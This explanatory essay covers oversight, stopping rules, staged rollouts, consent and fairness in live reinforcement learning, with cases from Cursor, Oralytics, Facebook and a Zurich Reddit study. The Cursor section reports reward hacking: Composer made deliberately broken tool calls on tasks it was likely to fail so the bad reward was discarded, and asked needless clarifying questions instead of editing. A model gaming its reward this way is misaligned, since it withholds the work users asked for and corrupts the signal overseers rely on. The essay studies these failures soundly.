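In Pong, a human overseer needed about 4.4 hours to label 120 catastrophes, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one catastrophe in every 166 observations. If the agent already avoided most catastrophes, they might appear in only one in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same number would take 110 days of continuous watching. Montezuma's Revenge, a harder game with many ledges to fall from, was expected to take at least a year. Labelling takes longer as the agent gets safer, because the overseer sees fewer examples of what to block.

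*A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) also calls the labour prohibitive for complex real-world tasks. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a robot system in which a second learned agent decides when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control. A human can still take over. This could reduce the human's work, but if the second agent misses a danger, the human has to notice it without being alerted.

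### Asking about imagined behaviour

A person can also judge an action before an agent takes it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues developed ReQueST, a method for doing this, with DeepMind (*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, 2019). The method first learns a model of how the world responds to actions. It then generates hypothetical sequences of behaviour, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. These labels train a reward model, which predicts how the user would judge new behaviour. The agent acts only after this training, using both models to plan.

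Each question is the imagined sequence τ that maximises:

J(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

J measures how useful the question is, p is the sequence's probability under the world model, and λ determines how realistic the sequence must be. The user is asked about four kinds of behaviour: sequences on which several reward models disagree, those with high predicted reward, those with low predicted reward, and those unlike anything the user has labelled. The high-reward sequences can reveal reward hacking before the agent acts, and the low-reward ones provide examples of danger.

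In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent trained in one corner and started its test in the opposite corner, near a trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. The comparison methods did not learn to recognise any of these states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also did better in an image-based car-racing game.

Simulated users gave all the answers, so the experiments didn't test whether people would recognise the dangers. Reddy and colleagues trained the world model on random actions in the environment, which would be unacceptable on a hospital ward, though they note that safe expert demonstrations could be used instead. A model built only from safe demonstrations may predict dangerous situations badly, in which case the user would be judging the wrong consequences. Leike and Reddy (2019) acknowledge in *Learning human objectives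 by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* that world models are hard to obtain for visually complex settings.

### Whether a person can keep checking

An agent that doesn't recognise a danger won't ask about it. Unfamiliarity is a useful warning sign, but an irreversible action can look routine. A coding agent may have deleted hundreds of test databases with permission before it deletes a real one with a similar name. Requiring approval for every action that could destroy data on a live system is safer, however confident the agent is, but someone still has to list those actions.

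Asking more often also encourages operators to approve requests by habit. Suppose an operator receives 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Reading each for 30 seconds takes 100 minutes a day. Over 250 working days she sees 50,000 requests, of which 50 are dangerous. If she reads carefully and catches 95% of those, two or three get through. If she approves by habit and catches only 20%, 40 get through. She approves more than 99.9% of requests in both cases, so her approval rate does not show whether she is reading them.

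*Trial without Error* tested oversight under favourable conditions. The overseers were two of the paper's authors, who had helped define the catastrophes and worked for only a few hours on a slowed-down game. Their labels still contained enough mistakes to matter. Gu and colleagues point out that safe reinforcement learning methods often ignore the possibility that people give wrong safety signals. An operator handling requests between other tasks will probably do worse, though the game results can't show by how much.

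A deployer can measure this by occasionally inserting harmless test requests that the operator should refuse. The deployer can also cut the number of requests. If the agent sent only five a day but still included every dangerous one, one request in 25 would be dangerous, and reading them carefully would take two and a half minutes.

The agent may also act too fast for a human to check each action. Saunders and colleagues put the minimum human time per observation at about 0.1 seconds, and their overseers averaged 0.8 seconds in Pong. If a trainer ran a million rollouts with 20 shell commands each, checking every command at 0.8 seconds would take 185 days without a break. The real time would be longer, because a shell command takes longer to understand than a frame of Pong.

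Software can often wait for a person's decision. Saunders and colleagues suggest blocking any action that might lead to a new kind of situation, so that a person can review it later. But a patient may get worse while an insulin decision waits for review. The deployer of such a system needs a safe default for when nobody answers, and has to test that default like any other action.

### What the responsible person needs

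Suppose the hospital names the nurse on shift as responsible for the dosing system's unusual doses. She controls only her answers to the system's requests. The vendor wrote the rule that determines when the system asks, and the hospital decided how many patients she has and how long the system waits for her. If the system gives a dangerous dose without asking, her approval record won't include it, so the hospital has to compare that record with all the doses given to find such doses.

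The clinician's approval is a real check only if she has the time and knowledge to judge the request and can refuse it without being penalised for the delay. Otherwise it does little except make her the easiest person to blame. The request should state what the dose is for, what could go wrong, whether staff could reverse the effect and what happens if she refuses. The hospital should record her answer, what the screen showed her and how long she had to decide.

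Where possible, the developer should make the action reversible before relying on anyone's approval. For example, a coding agent can move files to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, so if someone approves a deletion by mistake, the files can be restored during that time. Insulin can't be removed once it has been injected, so a hospital should save its nurses' attention for decisions like this.

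## Running a live trial and knowing when to stop

Limits and mentors reduce the harm from trial actions but won't prevent all of it. Whoever runs a live trial has to notice harm quickly and be able to end the trial. The team should decide how to do both before the first trial action, because a bad result is easier to explain away once a trial is under way.

### The written plan

The plan should first list the permitted trial actions. For the hospital's dosing system, the plan might allow doses within one unit of the ward's usual protocol, never more than ten units an hour, and only for adults whose latest glucose reading is above 140 mg/dL. The agent may not try any other action, even one with promising estimates.

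The plan also needs a stopping rule that specifies which results end the trial. For a death or another irreversible harm, the team can stop at the first case and investigate. Minor harms also occur under the baseline policy, so the team should stop only when their number reaches a set threshold. Suppose 1% of a coding agent's sessions normally end in a complaint, or about 10 in every 1,000. If the team stops the trial when a batch of 1,000 sessions produces 18 or more complaints, it would stop a policy that matches the baseline in about 1.4% of batches, and a policy with twice as many complaints in about 70%. Over 20 batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%. If that is too high, the team should set a different threshold before the trial, since raising it after an alarm defeats its purpose.

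A trial should also have a maximum length. Once the trial's question is settled, or clearly won't be, each further trial action exposes somebody to risk for no benefit.

### Recording the probability of every action

The program should record each action together with the probability that the policy gave it. Off-policy evaluation divides by this probability, so the trial's data are much less useful without it. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models on conversations between people and GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. An unbiased update would have required the probabilities with which those older models chose their words, which the dataset didn't include. The team used a biased approximation instead, and it still improved most benchmark scores. A party that runs its own trial can easily record the probabilities and avoid this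 problem.

Recalculating the probabilities later is less reliable than recording them. Federico Cassano of Cursor explains in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the same model version can give slightly or sometimes very different probabilities for the same words when the trainer recalculates them. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, attributes this mainly to rounding, which makes the result depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers.

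If the agent has only a few possible actions, the program can also log the probabilities of those it didn't take. For example, if the probability of a ten-unit dose rises from 0.01% to 2% within a week, the team can see the change before many patients have received that dose.

The log must identify the checkpoint too, because newer ones may have replaced it by the time a user discovers a serious bug.

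### A small share of traffic, compared with the baseline

Suppose a company wants to try a new policy in a coding agent that handles a million sessions a day. It can give the new policy to a random 1% of users and leave the others on the baseline. If the new policy destroys files in one session in 1,000, it will do so about 10 times a day, instead of 1,000 times if every user had it.

The company should test both groups at the same time, because complaints may rise for unrelated reasons, such as a faulty editor update. It should also choose users at random. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor's method with open software, suggests starting with users who opt in to experiments. These users may be more skilled than average and catch mistakes that others would miss. The company can still start with them, but it should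 divide them at random between the two policies and expect worse results when it moves on to everyone else.

Comparing the new policy with the baseline works well for common outcomes but badly for rare ones. If the baseline causes a harm in one session in 10,000 and the new policy doubles that rate, the company needs about 235,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the new policy receives 1% of traffic, reaching that number takes more than three weeks.

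### What a trial without harm shows

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 3,000 trials without harm, the company knows only that the rate of harm is probably below 1 in 1,000. At a million trials a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 harms a day. If one of the 3,000 trials did cause harm, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 630. To show that the rate is below one harm a day, the company would need three million trials without harm.

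Even these figures are optimistic if the trials are not independent. Suppose the 3,000 sessions came from 30 users with 100 sessions each, and the agent does damage only on computers with an unusual set-up. The company has then tested only 30 computers, and nearly one in ten of all its users could have that set-up. Unreported harm also weakens the result. If users report only a tenth of the harms, 3,000 trials without a report are consistent with a harm rate of about 1 in 100, or 10,000 harms a day.

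Frequent releases make the problem worse because evidence about one checkpoint may not apply to the next. Suppose a checkpoint serves all users for five hours without causing any harm. It could still cause an average of three harms every five hours, or about 14 a day. With more traffic, the upper limit on harms per user would be lower, but more users would be exposed, so the daily figure would stay the same. The company can combine results from several checkpoints only if it has good reason to think their harm rates are similar.

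### Widening, holding or reverting

A staged release increases the share of traffic as evidence accumulates. The table shows a schedule of three-day stages for one unchanged checkpoint at a million sessions a day.

| Share of sessions | Sessions so far, all without harm | Highest plausible harm rate | Harms a day this would allow at full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
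| 10% | 330,000 | 1 in 110,000 | 9 |
| 100% | 3,330,000 | 1 in 1.1 million | 0.9 |

The company should widen the trial only when it has reached the planned number of sessions, no stopping rule applies, and the main results fall short of the baseline by no more than a margin it wrote down beforehand. If the results are unclear, it should keep the trial at its current size. It should also set a time limit for this, or a mediocre policy can stay in use for months because nobody has proved it bad. If a stopping rule applies, the company should return everyone to the baseline policy and suspend learning while people investigate.

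Reverting to the baseline policy prevents further trial actions but does not undo earlier ones. Deleted files stay deleted, and insulin already given keeps lowering blood sugar. The team should also rehearse the switch, since a baseline policy that nobody has run for a year may no longer work with the current software.

### Who may stop the trial

The plan should name someone who may stop the trial without asking anyone, at every hour that it runs. This could be the senior nurse on shift for the ward, or the engineer on call for a coding agent. If a trial causes 1,000 harms a day, waiting six hours for a manager's approval allows about 250 more. The person needs a working stop control and an assurance that nobody will penalise them for a false alarm. Restarting can require a second person's agreement, because delaying a restart usually does much less harm than delaying a stop.

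Software can apply the counting rules faster than any person, but it won't recognise a harm that nobody listed. Clinical trials often have a data and safety monitoring board, a committee that reviews participants' safety and can judge evidence gathered over weeks. Somebody on duty still has to deal with an emergency at night. That person must have the authority to act on a warning and must use it, since warnings alone may not stop a run, as happened at OpenAI in 2026.

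### Cursor's real-time RL

Cursor calls its live training of Composer "real-time RL", which Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026. Each five-hour cycle uses billions of tokens from users' sessions to update all of the model's weights. Before releasing each new checkpoint, Cursor runs it on test suites that include its own benchmark, CursorBench.

Cursor wants a short cycle because the policy gradient is an average over what the current policy does, so data from an older checkpoint no longer quite fit. Jackson and colleagues say that even fresh data give a noisy signal and that progress takes large batches. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, Dzhulgakov says that a simulator allows 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, while a live user provides only one. A bad attempt in simulation wastes some computing time, he says, but with real users "effectively you're doing A/B tests", so the model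 has to meet a much higher standard first. Cursor therefore trains Composer in simulation before using real-time RL.

In an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes, margins of error or the share of traffic involved. If 80% of edits had stayed before the change and the increase is relative, 81.8% stayed afterwards. About 7,300 independent edits in each group would usually be enough to detect that difference, and Cursor could easily have had that many, so the gain may well be real. But even if none of 7,300 edits caused severe harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in every 2,400 edits.

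Jackson and colleagues also report two reward hacks. Cursor originally discarded sessions in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken calls as failures. In the other hack, Composer habitually asked clarifying questions, which showed up as a falling rate of edits.

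The reward for Cursor Tab, the company's code-suggestion model, shows why doing nothing can pay. In a simplified version that Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

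The model should therefore make no suggestion when p is below 25%, which is what Cursor wants from Tab because bad suggestions distract people. Composer exploited a similar feature of its reward by asking questions, but in that case the user had asked for an edit. The simplified Tab reward also gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion that introduces a security flaw.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are more likely to expose reward hacking in live training, because they complain when the model doesn't do its job. This argument is convincing for failures that users notice quickly. At the time, users typically reacted within an hour of an edit. A flaw that takes a month to appear will not affect the decision to release the next checkpoint, and may never affect the reward. Cassano expects the interval between checkpoints to lengthen as Composer takes on longer tasks, which would leave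 more time to notice problems.

Simulated training needs monitoring too. According to The Indian Express's *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor said that training on many more synthetic tasks had made its next model more prone to reward hacking, and that its monitoring tools had found the problems.

Authority over a live system can also pass to different people. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had finished buying the company, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on 30 November. After a takeover, the new owner should check that the engineers who could stop a release before the sale can still do so.

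### HeartSteps and Oralytics

Susan Murphy's research group at Harvard has helped to build several health apps that learn during a trial, including Oralytics and HeartSteps, which encourages physical activity. In both, the researchers fixed in advance how far the algorithm could move the probability of sending a message. Oralytics decides twice a day whether to send a prompt, using this function, as *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* explains:

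ρ(x) = L_min + (L_max − L_min) / [1 + c × exp(−bx)]ᵏ

Here x is the estimated benefit of a prompt in the current situation, and b, c and k determine the shape of the curve. The algorithm averages ρ over the plausible values of x to get the probability of sending the prompt. This probability stays between L_min and L_max, however high or low the estimated benefit.

If the probability of sending a prompt were kept between 0.2 and 0.8, for example, a participant with 140 decision points over 70 days would get between 28 and 112 prompts on average. The limits also make the data more useful for evaluating another policy later. Prompting and not prompting each keep a probability of at least 0.2, so no single decision has a weight above 5 in that evaluation.

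The researchers introduced Oralytics in stages, starting with a 10-person pilot in spring 2023. They made changes and began the main trial that autumn, enrolling about five new participants every two weeks. The algorithm updated its policy once a week. Staff checked every day whether anyone had received too many or too few prompts, and contacted the software engineers if so. The team saved the action probabilities, random seeds and code versions so it could reproduce the algorithm's decisions.

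*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitoring system that classes problems as red, yellow or green. Red problems harm participants' experience or the scientific value of the data and need immediate attention. Yellow problems prevent the algorithm from learning or personalising. Green problems only need to be recorded so that analysts can account for them later.

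Fallbacks keep many failures from reaching the red level. Every morning, Oralytics prepared a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days and saved it on the participant's phone. If the phone could not get a new schedule, it used the saved one. If the algorithm could not prepare a personalised schedule, it gave each prompt a 0.5 probability of being sent. When new data were missing or malformed, the algorithm stored what it had but did not learn from it.

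The main trial, which ended in July 2024 with 79 participants, used all three fallbacks. The algorithm crashed twice, so phones used their saved schedules. It lost contact with its database three times and sent prompts at random instead. The team had not found the reasons for these lost connections when it published. As more people joined, the algorithm made more data requests than another part of the system accepted, and got empty replies.

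Staff, rather than the automatic checks, found one of the most serious failures when they noticed that only a few participants had prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working properly, but the program that passed its schedules to the phones had not waited long enough and had sent some people blank ones. Engineers fixed it the next business day. Monitoring that covers only the learning algorithm can easily miss a failure like this, so somebody should also check what participants receive.

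Trella and colleagues used similar monitoring in MiWaves, a trial with 122 young adults who wanted help reducing their cannabis use. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants without updating the algorithm, which then gave some people treatments meant for others. The team fixed the error within a day and classed it as yellow. On a hospital ward, giving one patient another patient's insulin dose would be red. The random fallback is acceptable only because an unnecessary prompt does little harm. A dosing system that loses its data has to return the decision to clinicians.

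*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that without dedicated monitoring, failures in such systems can spread quickly and without anyone noticing. The two trials support this, but they show little about whether the apps improve health, because every participant received the app. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* mentions a randomised controlled trial of Oralytics planned for spring 2025.

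### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including some software, before companies can sell them. A significant change to a device normally requires another review, which is impractical for a system that retrains regularly. In December 2022, Congress authorised the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The company can then make the planned changes without a new application.

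The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the company describe the planned changes, set out how it will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For the hospital's dosing system, the vendor might plan to retrain the model every three months on new patient records, keeping the cap of ten units an hour. It would specify the test data and the highest acceptable rate of low glucose readings, and keep the old version if the new one failed. Raising the cap to fifteen units would fall outside this plan and normally need a new application.

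Cursor's cycle resembles such a plan in that each checkpoint must pass tests before release. But Cursor chooses the tests and the pass mark, and can change both at any time. Its product is not a medical device, so the FDA has no role. When all of a model's weights can change, it is also hard to specify limits on its behaviour in advance. Oralytics comes closer to what the FDA asks for, because its algorithm could change only the probability of a prompt, within limits the researchers had set.

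A release every five hours is about 1,750 versions a year. The FDA's guidance allows automatic updates, so a plan could cover frequent ones, but the vendor would have to complete the promised tests for each version. If those tests had to show in patients that a severe harm occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 doses, each version would need about 300,000 doses without such a harm. A hospital that gives 1,000 doses a day would take 300 days to give that many. The vendor would therefore have to rely on simulation and fixed limits for most of its evidence, or release new versions much less often.

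Approval of the plan would not permit the vendor to experiment on patients. If the dosing system chose some doses partly to learn from them, the vendor would probably also have to follow the FDA's separate rules for clinical investigations.

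## The people exposed to trial actions and their consent

A person who receives a trial action bears its risk, while most of what the system learns from it benefits later users and the developer. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) treats exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, since the system passes over the action that looks best only for their benefit. The imbalance is smaller for people who keep using the system. A programmer who uses a coding assistant every day benefits from earlier trials, including her own, while a patient who spends one day on the ward after heart surgery gains almost nothing from what the system learns by treating her.

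### Why users avoid trial actions

In many services the system only recommends and the user decides. Economists use the term incentivised exploration for the problem of getting such users to try uncertain options. In 2014, Kremer, Mansour and Perry studied a planner who controls what users know, and Frazier and colleagues studied one who pays them. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) explains the first approach in detail.

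Suppose an app recommends one of two new restaurants. Meals at A are either all worth 8 points or all worth 4, with equal probability, so 6 on average. Meals at B are either all worth 10 or all worth 0, also with equal probability, so 5 on average. The first diner chooses A and learns that its meals are worth 8. If the app publishes this, no self-interested diner will ever try B, because 8 is more than 5. But if 1,000 more diners are coming, one of them should try B. That diner would give up 3 points on average, but there is a 50% chance that B would turn out to be 2 points better for each of the other 999, an expected gain of 999 points in total.

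The app could pay one diner slightly more than the cash value of 3 points to try B. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (2015) notes that this approach assumes the planner, here the app, can see which option the user chose. A planner who sees only the result cannot use payments to steer users to the best choices.

The app could also keep the first diner's result to itself. If A turned out to be worth 4, it recommends B to the second diner. If A turned out to be worth 8, it recommends B slightly less than a third of the time. The second diner knows this rule but not the result. Consider six equally likely cases, three with a bad A and three with a good one. She gets a recommendation for B in the three bad cases and in at most one of the good ones. Over those four cases A is worth (4 + 4 + 4 + 8)/4 = 5 on average, the same as B. Because the app recommends B slightly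 less often than that in the good cases, A's average is just below 5, and she does best to follow the advice. Slivkins gives the highest probability with which the app can get her to try B:

(8 − 6) / (8 − 5) = 2/3

If the app told her everything, she would try B only half the time.

With full information, the diner would get 8 points half the time and an average of 5 otherwise, or 6.5 overall. Under the app's rule, she gets an average of about 6, the same as if she had never opened the app. She loses the roughly half a point that the app's information could have given her so that the app can learn something for later diners.

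With many diners, the app can spread this cost by hiding a few trials among many good recommendations. Slivkins proves that users will follow the advice if:

share of trials < 1/3 × average advantage of B, counting it as zero whenever B looks worse

Half the time, B looks better by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the limit is 1/60. Even at that rate, the first trial would come after about 60 diners on average. The method fails if nothing the app could learn about A would make B look better. For example, if A were worth either 8 or 6, no recommendation could persuade a diner who knew the rule to try B, and the app would have to pay.

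### Whether withholding is acceptable

In Slivkins's model, users know the rule the app uses to choose recommendations, and following a recommendation is their best choice given what they know, so the app doesn't lie. But the method works only because the app hides that the usual option looks better, which would change a diner's mind. Hiding this is tolerable for a dinner if the company publishes the rule, but it is not acceptable for a dose of insulin, because it is what a patient most needs to know before agreeing.

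The argument for withholding information also assumes that the planner wants what is best for users as a whole. Slivkins expects companies' goals to typically align well with those of their users. But a company that earned commission from restaurant B could use the same secrecy to send diners there even if it knew B was worse, and the diners could not tell the difference.

Withholding information may not work on real people. Slivkins acknowledges that they may dislike being singled out for exploration or refuse advice that comes without evidence. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) adds that the planner can't guarantee users will follow its advice if they have information it doesn't know about. For example, a diner who has heard from a friend that A is excellent may ignore a recommendation for B.

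Payment is more honest because users can know they are taking part in a trial. But a fixed sum attracts mainly people who need the money, so poorer users may take most of the risk.

A dosing system or coding agent that acts directly doesn't have to persuade or pay anyone to accept a trial action. This solves the developer's incentive problem but removes the user's chance to refuse a particular trial.

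### How the burden falls on different groups

Even if the total burden is small, one group may bear most of it. Raghavan and colleagues show that a larger group can make a smaller one worse off just by using the same system. In their example, drivers cross a river by one of two bridges, and an algorithm that gives a bonus for uncertainty, like the upper confidence bound method, chooses the route. Of a million drivers, 950,000 belong to the majority and can reach only the top bridge. Among the 50,000 in the minority, 47,500 can reach only the bottom bridge and 2,500 can reach both, so the algorithm has a choice only for those 2,500.

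The majority supplies plenty of data about the top bridge, so the algorithm tends to send the 2,500 people in the minority over the bottom one to learn more about it. If the top bridge is faster, the minority lose time because of the majority's presence, since an algorithm serving the minority alone would have had more data about the bottom bridge and would have sent them over the top. If the bottom bridge is faster, the majority's presence helps them. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always come close to the better of the two results for the minority, the one with the majority present and the one without.

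The theorem describes how the loss grows with the number of drivers, but the loss in the example is tiny. With a million drivers, the bridges differ by 0.001 on a scale where an average trip scores about 0.5, so the 2,500 drivers can lose at most 2.5 points in total. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example somewhat pathological because it depends on a fixed number of rounds, and say the harm disappears over an unlimited period. Raghavan and colleagues themselves find that the harm essentially vanishes when users are varied enough for a greedy algorithm to learn without deliberate trials.

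Baek and Farias identify a more persistent problem, in which exploration falls on one group. Suppose two groups of patients can both receive an inferior drug that the algorithm still has to test. A patient who takes it loses 0.5 in the first group and 0.7 in the second, because the second group has a better alternative. A policy that minimises total regret eventually tests the drug only on the first group, and the second benefits from the results without taking it. Baek and Farias prove that, under broad conditions, every policy with the lowest possible long-run regret concentrates exploration in this way.

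Their remedy comes from bargaining theory. A group's gain, u, is the regret it would have had if the system had learned from that group alone, minus its regret in the shared system. The policy maximises:

log(u of the first group) + … + log(u of the last group)

The logarithm falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, so the policy can't leave any group with no benefit from sharing. The logarithm also gives the same gain more weight when it goes to a group that has gained little.

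Baek and Farias applied this to warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between patients. They used records of 5,700 patients and had the policy choose a low, medium or high dose. The figures below are each group's long-run regret divided by the logarithm of the number of patients.

| Group | Learning alone | Lowest total regret | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
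| Race B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Race C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All races | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| Under 70 | 164.7 | 151.6 | 149.3 |
| 70 and over | 78.0 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| All ages | 242.8 | 174.8 | 178.7 |

Under the policy with the lowest total regret, group C gains 7.6 from sharing, while group B gains 69.2. Bargaining raises C's gain to 24.6 and increases total regret by only 1%. When patients are divided by age instead, bargaining changes the groups' gains less and raises total regret more, by about 2%.

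Baek and Farias calculated these results from past records, using the dose model they had fitted to the same data, so no patient received a trial dose. Under the "fair" policy, group C still has the most regret, because it would have had the most on its own, and group B's regret is more than four times as high as before. A hospital that adopted the policy would have to explain to a patient in group B why her race had raised her chance of getting a trial dose. Dividing regret fairly between groups also does not help the individual patient who gets the wrong dose.

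### Medical standards for autonomous experiments

In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues discussed the ethics of systems that experiment on people autonomously. They wrote that large-scale experiments on users were not new, but that autonomous ones raised unanswered questions, which were urgent because they concerned critical infrastructure such as transport and health. In an ordinary experiment, a person decides what to try and can explain the decision, whereas an exploring agent may choose a different trial for every user, and nobody may know about a particular trial until it has happened.

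Medicine has three standards that could apply. The first is informed consent: a person knows the purpose and risks of the trial and can refuse without losing ordinary care. This is difficult to get for the hospital's dosing system. Patients may be sedated on the first day after surgery, so the hospital should ask them before the operation. The system also keeps changing, so nobody can tell a patient exactly which dose she might get. She can still agree to a range, such as doses within one unit of the usual protocol, but not to any dose the system may learn to give.

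Equipoise is genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Exploration algorithms don't check for it. The upper confidence bound method can give a patient the treatment with the worse record because few people have tried it. With so little data, the profession could reasonably consider the question open, but a doctor choosing for that patient alone would choose the other treatment. A hospital can reduce this conflict by limiting trials to doses its clinicians disagree about and reviewing that list as results come in.

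The remaining standard is independent review, in which a committee with no stake in the result approves the plan. The committee can approve the reward, the permitted actions and the stopping rule, but not each choice of an agent that acts every hour.

Companies that test changes on websites usually don't apply these standards. Data & Society's *Letter on Proposed Changes to the Common Rule*, on the US rules for research on people, says the ethical problems of data science do not translate easily into the existing regulations. In the two best-known disputes, people rather than a learning agent designed the experiments, but the users were in the same position as users of an exploring system.

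### Facebook's emotion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on 689,003 users, showing some of them fewer positive posts in their news feeds and others fewer negative ones. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment, which tested whether emotions spread between people without direct contact. The researchers counted the emotional words in what these users then wrote. Users who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones.

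Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* reports that users in the Facebook study had agreed only to the company's standard terms of service, and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. Both points caused an outcry when the results appeared in June 2014. The journal responded in July with an *Editorial Expression of Concern* (2014), admitting that participants may not have known about the experiment and had no chance to opt out, according to Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users Faces Blowback*.

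The small effect is only a partial defence because it is an average. The change could have seriously distressed one user in 10,000, about 70 people, without noticeably affecting the word counts. To exclude people at risk and ask participants how they felt afterwards, the researchers would have had to tell at least some of them about the study.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

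Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether language models could change people's opinions on r/ChangeMyView. In this Reddit forum of almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". The researchers' unreviewed draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how accounts run with AI replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply:

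- A generic reply used only the post. It won a delta 17% of the time.
- A personalised reply also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views, which another model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. It won a delta 18% of the time.
- A reply in the community's style came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. It won a delta 9% of the time.

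Human replies received a delta, which marks a changed view, about 3% of the time. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI replies. They also discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts because someone had deleted them.

The researchers told the posters nothing during the experiment, arguing that disclosure at the time would have made the study unfeasible. They had ethics approval, checked every comment for harmful content and planned to disclose the experiment afterwards. But some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In an announcement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the forum's moderators also said that the researchers had switched from the approved "values based arguments" to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission. iAfrica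 reports that the university's ethics committee had advised that participants "should be informed as much as possible".

The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025 and told users on 26 April. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls it one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they are talking to humans on Reddit. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised to scrutinize studies more strictly, including by coordinating with communities before experiments. It declined to oppose publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports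 that Reddit, which had not known about the experiment, announced formal legal demands against the researchers.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, which exposed nobody to trial actions. The live experiment could test whether the original poster would change her mind, which a downloaded copy can't show. That advantage is a reason to ask for permission, which the moderators say they would have refused. Other readers of the threads also saw the false life stories, although the researchers counted only the posters as observations.

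### The case for testing without asking

Companies often change their products without asking users. If a company gives everyone an untested change that makes some users miserable, it may never find out, because it has no comparison group. Trying the change on a random 1% first would harm about a hundredth as many people and give the company a chance to notice the harm. It seems odd to require consent for the trial but not for the untested change. A strict consent rule might lead companies to stop testing and release changes to everyone.

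This is a strong argument for testing a change that the company would otherwise have released without a test. In that case, a general notice and an easy way to opt out are probably enough if any harm would be minor and reversible. Cursor's training on its users' reactions could meet this standard for ordinary edits, but not for commands that might destroy a customer's data.

The argument is much weaker when nobody would have released the change. Without the Zurich experiment, the forum's users would not have met those invented people. An exploring agent often tries actions that nobody would consider applying to everyone, such as giving a randomly drawn dose.

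Many people can be exposed overall even if each trial includes only a small share of users. Thomke (2020) reports in *Companies Are Running Experiments on Millions of Users Every Year* that firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google each run more than ten thousand online experiments a year. If each experiment included a random 1% of a firm's users, the average user would be in about 100 experiments a year.

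Third parties never used the product, so they have accepted no terms, have no setting to turn off and may get no benefit from what the system learns. A pedestrian under a drone, for example, cannot opt out of its next manoeuvre. A smaller trial exposes fewer third parties but still gives them no choice. The company cannot ask them for consent, so it has to keep trial actions away from them, for instance by closing off the test area or cutting an agent's access to outside computers. The exception is an action that affects someone's property, where the company can ask the owner.

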